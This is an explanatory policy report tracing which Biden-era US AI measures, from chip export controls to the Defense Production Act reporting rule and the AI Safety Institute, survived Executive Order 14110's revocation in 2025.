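# Which Biden-era US frontier AI measures survived the 2025 change of administration

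## What did the Biden administration leave in place, and what did rescinding Executive Order 14110 undo?

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the Biden administration issued a series of measures on artificial intelligence. Some dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are usually those trained with the most computing power. Others dealt with AI in everyday decisions, such as software that sorts job applicants or advises doctors. The best known measure was Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

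Congress had little part in this policy. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes Biden's reliance on executive power to lawmakers' failure to agree on legislation. Trump's rescission of Order 14110 undid far less than all of Biden's measures, because they took several legal forms and only eight of the 21 in the table below came entirely from that order.

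### How a new president ends each kind of measure

How quickly a president can undo a predecessor's policy depends on the policy's form. The Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, made this point when Trump first took office, in work that the Federation of American Scientists summarised in *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that it has legal force only where it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or a statute, and that a later president can generally revoke it at will. Richards finds no clear difference of substance between an executive order and a presidential memorandum except the title, but most executive orders must be published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, while a president can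 keep a memorandum out of it. A national security memorandum is a presidential memorandum on defence and intelligence matters, so a later president can generally revoke it too.

A final rule is much harder to remove. An agency writes it under authority from Congress, and it binds companies and citizens. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, the agency must usually publish a proposal, take public comments, publish the final text and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The Act defines rulemaking to include repeal, so an agency normally has to repeat these steps to remove a rule, according to *Presidential Transitions* (2024) from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). If someone sues, the agency must also persuade a court that it had good reasons. According to the CRS's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025), that means explaining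 the change of course, answering the factual findings behind the old rule and considering people who had relied on it.

Agencies have tried to avoid the process for repealing a rule by postponing the rule instead, but courts have mostly stopped them, treating a suspension as a repeal. Short delays are treated differently. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency delayed 30 rules by 60 days without first asking for comments, explaining that the rules were about to take effect, which made seeking comments impractical and contrary to the public interest. Congress can act faster under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it strike down a recent final rule by a joint resolution that the president must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. The agency may not then issue substantially the same rule without a new law. Of the previous administration's rules, the Act covers only those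 from its last few months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued most of its chip rules as interim final rules, which bind people at once and are opened to comment afterwards. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) classes such rules as final agency actions, which can be challenged in court. To skip the comment stage, an agency must find "good cause" or use an exemption, such as the one for military and foreign affairs functions. That exemption covers repealing a rule as well as issuing one, so an interim final rule on exports can be fully binding and still be about as easy to withdraw as it was to impose.

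A proposed rule is a draft that an agency publishes for comment. It binds nobody, and a new administration can end it by doing nothing. Incoming presidents usually make sure of this with a freeze on new rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that every president since Ronald Reagan who took over from the other party has ordered one, and Trump did so again on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025) told agencies not to propose or issue any rule until an official he had chosen approved it. Agencies also had to withdraw rules that the Federal Register had received but not yet published, and to consider a 60-day delay for published rules that had not taken effect, according to the legal news site National Law Review.

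Guidance is a statement of how an agency reads the law or intends to act, and it creates no new legal duty. The agency can withdraw it without public comment unless a statute requires otherwise. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, can likewise replace the memoranda in which it tells other agencies how to run themselves with new ones. Voluntary agreements are the least binding, because no law enforces a company's promise and it can lapse without anyone formally ending it.

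A binding rule can also lose its effect without being repealed. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing the rule, which leaves it formally in force but makes its practical status "less clear", in the Congressional Research Service's words. Much the same happens if the agency chooses not to enforce the rule.

### What Executive Order 14110 contained

Biden addressed Executive Order 14110 mainly to federal agencies. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists its eight priorities as safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. The paper counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. A new White House AI Council of cabinet members and senior advisers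 coordinated the work.

The safety and security part of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) bore most directly on frontier models. In it, Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly capable model that poses, or could easily come to pose, a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. He told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and gather information from it for national defence, to make developers of such models report their training plans, their protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous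 abilities. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Researchers cited by Harris and Jaikaran estimated that no model in existence in 2023 exceeded that threshold, though OpenAI's GPT-4 was just below it.

Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. The White House science office had to design a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes technical standards, had to produce guidelines for testing models and a supplement on generative AI to its existing risk framework. The order called for an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security, a report on models whose weights anyone can download, and a national security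 memorandum.

Much of the rest of the order was not specific to frontier models. Biden wrote at length about workplace surveillance, personal data, and discrimination in hiring, housing and health care, and he linked the order to an earlier one on racial equity. Because Order 14110 combined security, safety and rights measures, hostility to any of them could threaten the others.

The order mostly assigned federal agencies tasks with deadlines. Where it applied to private companies, it did so through the Commerce Department, using powers that Congress had already granted.

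### The measures in place in January 2025

The table lists 21 measures from the Biden years, with the date, legal instrument and responsible body for each. The last column shows whether Biden assigned the work in Order 14110.

| | Measure | Date | Instrument | Agency | Assigned in Order 14110? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China | October 2022; tightened October 2023 and December 2024 | Mainly interim final rules | BIS | No |
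| 2 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with countries in tiers | January 2025 | Interim final rule | BIS | No |
| 3 | Export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models | January 2025 | Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS | No |
| 4 | Foundry due diligence rule: checks by chip manufacturers on their customers | January 2025 | Interim final rule | BIS | No |
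| 5 | Outbound investment rule: limits on US investment in Chinese AI and chips | October 2024 | Final rule, under an executive order of August 2023 | Treasury | No |
| 6 | Identification of foreign cloud customers | January 2024 | Proposed rule | Commerce | Yes |
| 7 | Reporting by frontier developers under the Defense Production Act | October 2023; draft rule September 2024 | Executive order, then proposed rule | BIS | Yes |
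| 8 | NSM-25, on AI in national security | October 2024 | National security memorandum | White House | Yes |
| 9 | Gene synthesis screening framework: checks on orders for synthetic DNA | April 2024 | Framework, with conditions on research funding | White House science office | Yes |
| 10 | Executive Order 14141, on AI data centres | January 2025 | Executive order | White House | No |
| 11 | AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | November 2023; agreements August 2024 | Office within NIST; voluntary agreements | NIST | In part |
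| 12 | AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | January 2023; profile July 2024 | Voluntary guidance | NIST | Profile only |
| 13 | AI 800-1, on preventing misuse of powerful models | July 2024; revised January 2025 | Draft guidance | NIST | Yes |
| 14 | Safety commitments by leading AI companies | July 2023 | Voluntary agreement | White House | No |
| 15 | AI Safety and Security Board | April 2024 | Advisory committee | Homeland Security | Yes |
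| 16 | M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | March 2024 | OMB memorandum | OMB | Yes |
| 17 | M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI | September 2024 | OMB memorandum | OMB | Yes |
| 18 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | October 2022 | Non-binding statement of principles | White House science office | No |
| 19 | Guidance on AI in hiring, work, housing and credit | 2022 to 2024 | Agency guidance | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Labor, Housing, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | In part |
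| 20 | Ban on discrimination through clinical decision tools | May 2024 | Final rule | Health and Human Services | No |
| 21 | Transparency about algorithms in health record software | January 2024 | Final rule | Health and Human Services | No |

Seven of the 21 measures were binding rules, counting the control on model weights separately from the AI Diffusion Rule that contained it. Four of the seven were BIS interim final rules. Only the outbound investment rule and the two health rules had gone through public comment before taking effect, so only those three had the full protection that the Administrative Procedure Act gives against a change of government. The other fourteen were drafts, directives, guidance, offices and promises, and a new administration could drop almost any of them without consulting the public.

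Some measures had a legal basis beyond Order 14110. OMB wrote M-24-10 partly to carry out the order, but Harris and Jaikaran note that it also followed two statutes, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. Trump could direct OMB to rewrite the memorandum, but only Congress could repeal the statutes.

None of the seven binding rules came from Order 14110. The order's two main proposals for regulating companies, on cloud and reporting, were still drafts when Trump revoked it.

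### What Trump revoked on 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 in bulk with other Biden orders and memoranda. It is entry (ggg) of the list in Section 2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Two months later, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump put the total at 78. He gave no reason specific to AI, and the opening paragraph of Order 14148 is about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation. The same list includes the February 2023 racial equity order, which Biden had cited in Order 14110 as a foundation for its civil rights work.

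The list does not include the August 2023 order behind the outbound investment rule, NSM-25, or Biden's order on AI data centres. The US Code notes reproduced by Counsel Stack date the data centre order to 14 January 2025, less than a week before the list.

In Section 3, Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the 78 documents and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. He also told the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. This put NSM-25 under review but did not revoke it.

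Rescinding the order immediately ended its standing instructions to agencies. They no longer had to follow Biden's eight priorities or answer to an AI Council. The rescission also removed the presidential directive behind the reporting requirement and ended recurring duties, such as the yearly assessment of AI risks to power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure, along with any unfinished tasks.

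Little was still due by 20 January 2025. Harris and Jaikaran's table lists 27 assignments on safety and security, 25 of them with a due date, and the first due date had passed for 23 of those. The two still to come were a round of security reviews of federal data, due two days later, and OMB guidance on labelling AI-generated content, due that June. Some work was unfinished even though its deadline had passed, including the reporting rule. But by then most of what the order could achieve by giving instructions had either happened or run late.

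### Why finished rules and reports did not fall with the order

When an executive order tells an agency to write a rule, the rule gets its legal force from the statute that Congress passed, not from the order. If the president withdraws the order, the statute and the rule both remain until the agency repeals the rule by the proper procedure. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule in 2024, the revocation alone would not have removed it. Trump's Order 14148 acknowledged this in standard language, requiring the White House to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and stating that nothing in it impaired authority that a statute had given to an agency.

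Guidance survives because NIST publishes its framework in its own name, and companies use it because they find it useful or their customers expect it. Revoking the order that asked for the generative AI profile did not withdraw the profile, though it removed one reason for NIST to keep it up to date. The order also called for a Treasury report on cyber risks in finance and a Commerce report on open-weight models. Finished reports are even safer than guidance, because revoking an order does not undo work an agency has already delivered. A new administration can still ignore a report's recommendations or take it off a website.

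The legal basis for the proposed cloud rule survived the rescission of Order 14110. Biden had based the proposal on emergency powers, under a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015. Order 14110 had amended that declaration. On 17 March 2025, in a letter to the Speaker of the House that opens the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump reported the revocation and added that the emergency "remains in effect". Harris and Jaikaran trace the idea of identifying cloud customers to Executive Order 13984, which Trump himself signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. His officials could still have finished the rule after January 2025.

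### The review under section 5 of Executive Order 14179

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order devoted to AI, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He announced at the start that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but its operative sections revoke nothing. They set out a new policy, a deadline for a plan, and a procedure for finding and removing what was left of Order 14110.

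Under section 5, Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser were to begin an immediate review of all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Order 14110. They were to identify any that were, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so where the law required a longer process. Until those changes were final, agencies were to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed. OMB was to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 within 60 days, by 24 March 2025.

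The test was whether a measure got in the way of the policy in section 2, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Protection from accidents and discrimination is not among these goals, and section 1 calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In early 2025, a Biden measure was therefore easier to defend if it concerned weapons or foreign adversaries, though this does not show that the argument worked in any given case.

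Despite its broad language, Section 5 covers only actions that agencies took under Order 14110. That leaves out the export controls, the outbound investment rule, the data centre order, both health rules and the Blueprint, though the administration could still change or repeal all of them through other reviews and powers. NSM-25, however, came under two reviews at once, because Biden had called for it in Order 14110 and Trump's order of 20 January covered every national security memorandum.

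### What the AI Action Plan reported

Order 14179 also called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, one day after the deadline. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and notes that the plan treats American dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. The law firm Paul Hastings counted more than 90 federal policy actions in it. Another law firm, McDermott Will & Emery, calls its goals nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. The plan could recommend that an agency repeal a rule, but the agency still had to repeal it.

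The AI Action Plan reports little about the section 5 review. It counts the revocation of Order 14110 among the steps already taken against red tape, but it does not list the actions that the three advisers had identified or say which of them agencies had since suspended or rescinded. Most of what it contains about Biden-era measures concerns future work. *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*, in the trade publication GRIP, reported that the White House was calling on agency heads to review Biden-era AI policies and revoke any that might impede innovation. Section 5 had ordered an "immediate" review of much the same material six months earlier. The plan does not make clear whether that review was unfinished or the reviewers thought it too narrow. Without an official list, the only way to establish what became of a measure is to look for the act that ended or changed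 it, such as a repeal notice in the Federal Register or a replacement memorandum, and in some cases there was no such act.

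## How are security, safety and rights measures told apart, and what counts as surviving?

Testing whether a security reason protected a Biden measure requires identifying the reason for it before checking whether it survived. This is difficult because Biden officials gave more than one serious reason for about half of the 21 measures and stressed different reasons to different audiences.

### Three signs of a measure's reason

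An official reason is a security rationale if it concerns a foreign adversary, a weapon, an attack or national defence. It is a safety rationale if it concerns accidents, unreliable behaviour or loss of control of AI systems. It is a rights rationale if it concerns discrimination, privacy, due process, or the protection of workers, patients or consumers.

Each measure is coded as security, safety or rights based on what officials wrote when they issued it: the legal authority they invoked, the purpose they stated and the harm they wanted to prevent. Press releases can help interpret the text but do not override it. If these point to different codes, the stated purpose decides the main one, since an agency may choose a statute simply for the powers it confers. A measure also gets an alternative code if officials gave a second reason at least a paragraph of argument or its own requirement.

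For many measures, the signs agree. The cloud proposal and gene synthesis screening, for example, are security measures on any reading. AGORA's archived copy of Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), shows that the cloud proposal rested on emergency powers and targeted "foreign malicious cyber actors". Biden placed gene synthesis screening under a heading about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons".

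The AI Diffusion Rule is nearly as clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited export-control and emergency-powers statutes as its authority, according to the copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). When it announced the rule, BIS warned of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and "human rights abuses, including mass surveillance". Those abuses come at the end of a list of threats to national security and foreign policy, which is too little to justify an alternative code.

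### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The reporting requirement for frontier developers rested on a defence statute, the Defense Production Act, but this is weaker evidence that it was a security measure than it seems. Congress defined "national defense" in the Act to include energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, and treated the international competitiveness of American industry as part of the subject, so an agency could justify many kinds of measures under it.

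The argument BIS made in the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), has four parts:

- Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software use AI, so the government needs to know which companies can build the most capable models and whether it should stimulate their development.
- Products built on these models may behave unpredictably, "potentially resulting in dangerous accidents", so the government needs to know how developers test them.
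- Hostile actors could disable or manipulate the models, so the government needs to know how developers protect them.
- "Foreign adversaries or non-state actors" could use the models to develop weapons, so the government needs the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

Three of the four are about defence, adversaries or attacks, so the rule's main code is security. Even in the part about accidents, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stressed that the military could not rely on unreliable products where the margin for error is small. In the BIS press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would "bolster our national defense".

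There is also a serious case for coding the reporting requirement as safety. Biden titled the relevant part of Order 14110 "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", and companies would have had to report tests of a model's ability to replicate itself, which concerns loss of control. A reader who suspects that BIS shaped its defence argument to fit the statute would code the requirement as safety.

### The AI Safety Institute

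The US AI Safety Institute has no single founding rule to classify, so its classification rests on what its parent agencies and the White House published about it while Biden was in office. NIST set it up at Biden's direction, and companies submitted models for testing voluntarily, so its legal authority doesn't show whether it was a security, safety or rights measure. Its purpose was safety, and NIST described its two core principles as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science".

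In slides from June 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, gave its mission as advancing the science of AI safety but planned an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security" (Kelly, *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Four months later, in NSM-25, Biden told the institute to seek to test at least two frontier models before release. The memorandum (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) lists what to look for: help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, malicious behaviour by the model acting on its own, and the ability to automate the building of other such models. Only the last two are close to the safety rationale.

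The institute then chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. One aim stated in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* is to "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation to undermine national security". Someone who read only that announcement would classify the institute as a security body.

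The main code is safety because its founders consistently stated that as its purpose. The alternative is security. This is the least certain of the 21 codes, and it matters more than most because so few measures have safety as their main code.

### NSM-25, the memorandum on national security

NSM-25 is coded mainly as a security measure. In it, Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it was slow to adopt AI. He addressed the memorandum mostly to departments and agencies with defence, intelligence or security duties, and devoted a section to protecting American AI from foreign spies.

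Biden's national security memorandum on AI also set limits. In its first paragraph, he called for using AI in national security "while protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety". He also told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to review their policies on algorithmic bias and on models trained on Americans' personal information. In the White House text, even the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing was to cover discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate".

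The alternative code is rights, because the rights provisions recur throughout the memorandum and restrict what the security agencies themselves may do. Safety would also be defensible, since much of the memorandum is about testing.

### The data centre order

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with security. Biden wrote that building AI in the United States would "help prevent adversaries from gaining access to, and using, powerful future systems". He then turned to economic competitiveness, clean energy, low electricity prices, small companies and construction workers. Only the first of the order's five guiding principles is about national security. The main task he set was industrial, finding federal land to lease for data centres and the clean power plants to supply them.

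The public statements that day were no more decisive. *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (Biden, 2025) focused on the clean energy transition and mentioned "strategic competition abroad" in passing. *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (Harris, 2025) gave competitive advantage and national security equal weight.

The order's main code is security, because that is the first purpose Biden gave and adversaries are the clearest source of harm he described. The alternative code is industrial policy, which is not one of the three rationales, so using it would remove the order from the comparison.

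### Codes for all 21 measures

Some less prominent measures could also plausibly be coded two ways. In Order 14110 Biden called for "safe and rights-respecting AI" in government, a phrase that covers both OMB memoranda. He listed the AI Risk Management Framework among his administration's steps on equity and civil rights, although most people know it as guidance on reliable systems. The AI Safety and Security Board was to advise on "security, resilience, and incident response" in critical infrastructure, a remit that covers ordinary failures as well as attacks.

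| | Measure | Main code | Alternative code | Deciding reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip and equipment controls on China | Security | None | Export-control law; Chinese military use |
| 2 | AI Diffusion Rule | Security | None | Export-control law; weapons and cyberattacks |
| 3 | Control on model weights | Security | None | Same rule, same reasons |
| 4 | Foundry due diligence rule | Security | None | Export-control law; diversion of chips to China |
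| 5 | Outbound investment rule | Security | None | Emergency powers; Chinese military technology |
| 6 | Identification of foreign cloud customers | Security | None | Emergency powers; foreign hackers |
| 7 | Defense Production Act reporting | Security | Safety | Defence needs; also accidents and reliability |
| 8 | NSM-25 | Security | Rights | Strategic competition; also limits on agencies |
| 9 | Gene synthesis screening | Security | None | Biological weapons |
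| 10 | Data centre order | Security | Industrial | Adversaries; also competitiveness and energy |
| 11 | AI Safety Institute | Safety | Security | Science of AI safety; also national security tests |
| 12 | AI Risk Management Framework and profile | Safety | Rights | Reliable systems; also fairness and privacy |
| 13 | AI 800-1 | Security | Safety | Deliberate misuse; also general safety practice |
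| 14 | Company safety commitments | Safety | Security | Testing before release; also protection of weights |
| 15 | AI Safety and Security Board | Security | Safety | Attacks on infrastructure; also system failures |
| 16 | M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | Rights | Safety | Harm from official decisions; also unsafe systems |
| 17 | M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI | Rights | Safety | As for M-24-10 |
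| 18 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Rights | None | Discrimination and privacy |
| 19 | Guidance on hiring, work, housing and credit | Rights | None | Workers, tenants and borrowers |
| 20 | Ban on discrimination through clinical tools | Rights | None | Discrimination against patients |
| 21 | Transparency in health record software | Rights | Safety | Protection of patients; also unreliable predictions |

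Eleven measures have an alternative code. If a link between rationale and survival holds under the main codes but not under the alternatives, it depends on a few judgements about wording and deserves little confidence.

The groups are also badly matched, and no coding rule can fix that. Most rights measures covered the government's own use of AI or particular sectors, such as hiring, housing, credit and health care. The Blueprint was broader, but none of the six rights measures was aimed at frontier models or their developers. If rights measures survived less often than security measures, the cause might be the reason given for them, their subject or the agency in charge.

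Legal form also varies with rationale. Five of the seven binding rules are security measures and the other two are rights measures, while all three safety measures relied on voluntary cooperation. Some rows are not independent, because a single decision about the AI Diffusion Rule could also settle the control on model weights.

### Outcome grades and the two dates

Each measure gets one of four grades.

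| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kept | In force or in use, with its main duties or work unchanged |
| Altered | Still operating, but with changed duties, scope or mission |
| Lapsed | Never finished, or no longer enforced or carried out, without a formal act ending it |
| Rescinded | Ended by a formal act, such as a revocation, repeal or withdrawal |

A measure survives if it is kept or altered. "Altered" covers anything from a small amendment to a drastic one, so the changes matter as much as the grade. A replacement text counts as an alteration if it carries over most of the old duties without a break. Where one row covers several documents, as with the guidance from four agencies, the grade reflects what happened to most of them.

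"Remade" is added to a grade when the government dropped a measure and later adopted a similar one. The new measure must require much the same thing of much the same people, so a new policy on the same topic is not enough. A remade measure still counts as not having survived, because the government dropped it first.

This report grades each measure as of December 2025 and again as of December 2026. Suppose an administration ended a reporting duty in early 2025 and imposed a similar one in mid-2026. Grading only in December 2025 would miss the new duty, while grading only in December 2026 would miss the period when companies had no duty to report. December 2025 is also too early for some measures, since an agency that has to repeal a rule through public comment may need more than a year.

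### Three traps

Only texts from before 20 January 2025 count towards a measure's code, which makes it harder to fit the codes to the outcomes. Without this rule, a supporter of the security explanation could call the AI Safety Institute a security body if it survived, or point to the word "safety" in its name if it closed, so neither outcome could count against the explanation. The protection is partial because anyone coding these measures now already knows the outcomes, but readers can check the quoted words and disagree.

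A renamed body can still count as surviving. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Whether it survived depends on whether the same office kept testing models and working with the same companies. If a body's mission changed along with its name, the grade is "altered", but a new name alone is not evidence of a new mission.

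A rule that is still on the books but not enforced should be graded "lapsed" rather than counted as surviving. In 2025 BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and said it would publish a formal rescission later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Such a rule stays on the books until BIS publishes the rescission.

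Labels for draft rules can be misleading in the same way. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes the Defense Production Act reporting rule as proposed but "not yet enacted". That label fits both a draft that officials are about to finish and one they have stopped working on. A draft counts as lapsed if the agency has neither finished nor withdrawn it by the reading date.

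## Why did the Defense Production Act reporting requirement disappear?

The requirement that frontier developers report to the government rested on the Defense Production Act, and BIS defended it mostly with arguments about weapons and adversaries. President Trump still revoked the executive order behind it on his first day in office. By then BIS had surveyed companies once and drafted a permanent rule, but had not finalized it.

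### Who had to report, and on what

Section 4.2 of Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. The department also had to require reports from anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster, meaning linked machines powerful enough to train such a model.

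Besides their training plans, protection of model weights and red-team results, developers had to report who owned and held the weights, how they protected training runs against sophisticated attackers, and what they had done in response to the tests. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. But Biden did not order companies to run any particular test, and section 4.2 did not allow Commerce to stop a release. Cluster owners had to report only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

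Besides the provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Biden set a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A computing cluster was covered by the reporting requirement if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold. It would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. These are minimum times, because 10²⁰ is a theoretical peak. At a third of that speed, the larger run would take about five weeks. Anyone who owned a reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model within weeks, and Commerce would have learned from the cluster reports who had that ability.

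Few companies came near these thresholds. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) said the requirements might not affect most AI systems.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. BIS later called the survey a pilot. It treats survey answers as confidential, so what the companies reported is not public.

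The White House said the survey's purpose was safety. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Buchanan added that companies "need to meet that bar", although no common standard for the tests existed yet. His remarks suggest a check on products before release, which was more than Biden had ordered in section 4.2.

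On 11 September 2024, BIS published its proposed rule in the Federal Register and gave the public until 11 October to comment. The proposal kept the main threshold and changed several other terms.

| | Order 14110 | BIS proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
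| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, one data centre | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it had trained a model or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify its answers. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters, so a single large training run would have kept a developer reporting for almost two years.

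Computing power alone would have triggered the duty to notify BIS. BIS would have considered the danger described in the definition of a dual-use model only later, when choosing its questions. This would have made the rule easy to apply, but a company could have owed reports on a harmless model.

### What remained after the revocation

Trump's revocation of Order 14110 left the power to collect the reports in place. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A 2012 executive order had delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it to BIS. In the proposed rule, BIS cited both the 2012 order and Order 14110 as authority. After the revocation, BIS could still have surveyed AI developers under the 2012 delegation, but the president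 no longer required it to.

BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposed rule. The latest clear sign of its status is the spring 2025 edition of the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules that agencies are working on. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the BIS entries that September. The reporting rule was still under "Final Rule Stage", eight months after Trump revoked the order behind it.

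That listing is weak evidence that officials intended to finish the rule. Export Compliance Daily marked new entries with an asterisk, and the reporting rule had none, so BIS had probably carried it over from an earlier edition. But officials had updated some entries on Biden's AI rules without removing this one, since the list also included a planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The quarterly reports never began because they depended on a rule that was never finalized. There is also no public sign that BIS surveyed frontier developers again. The measure is graded "rescinded" for both December 2025 and December 2026 because Trump formally revoked the instruction that created the duty. The draft rule alone would be graded "lapsed". The review of advanced models that Trump set up in June 2026 does not change the grade because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced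 Artificial Intelligence* explains, it is voluntary.

### What happened to the Defense Production Act

Most of the Act's powers, including the survey power, expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that in December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. H.R. 7688, a bill the Congressional Research Service (2026) described in August, would have added five more years.

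It is unclear whether Congress met the September deadline, but the government was still using the Act or its funding afterwards. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October on money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. On 16 November, the press release site Newsroom America published an announcement, filed under the Act's name, that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 organisations involved in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The pipeline money could have come from earlier funding, so the survey is the better sign that BIS still had its power to collect information.

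Trump used the Act freely for other purposes. He invoked it to increase mineral and energy production and, in June 2026, to deal with bottlenecks in making munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

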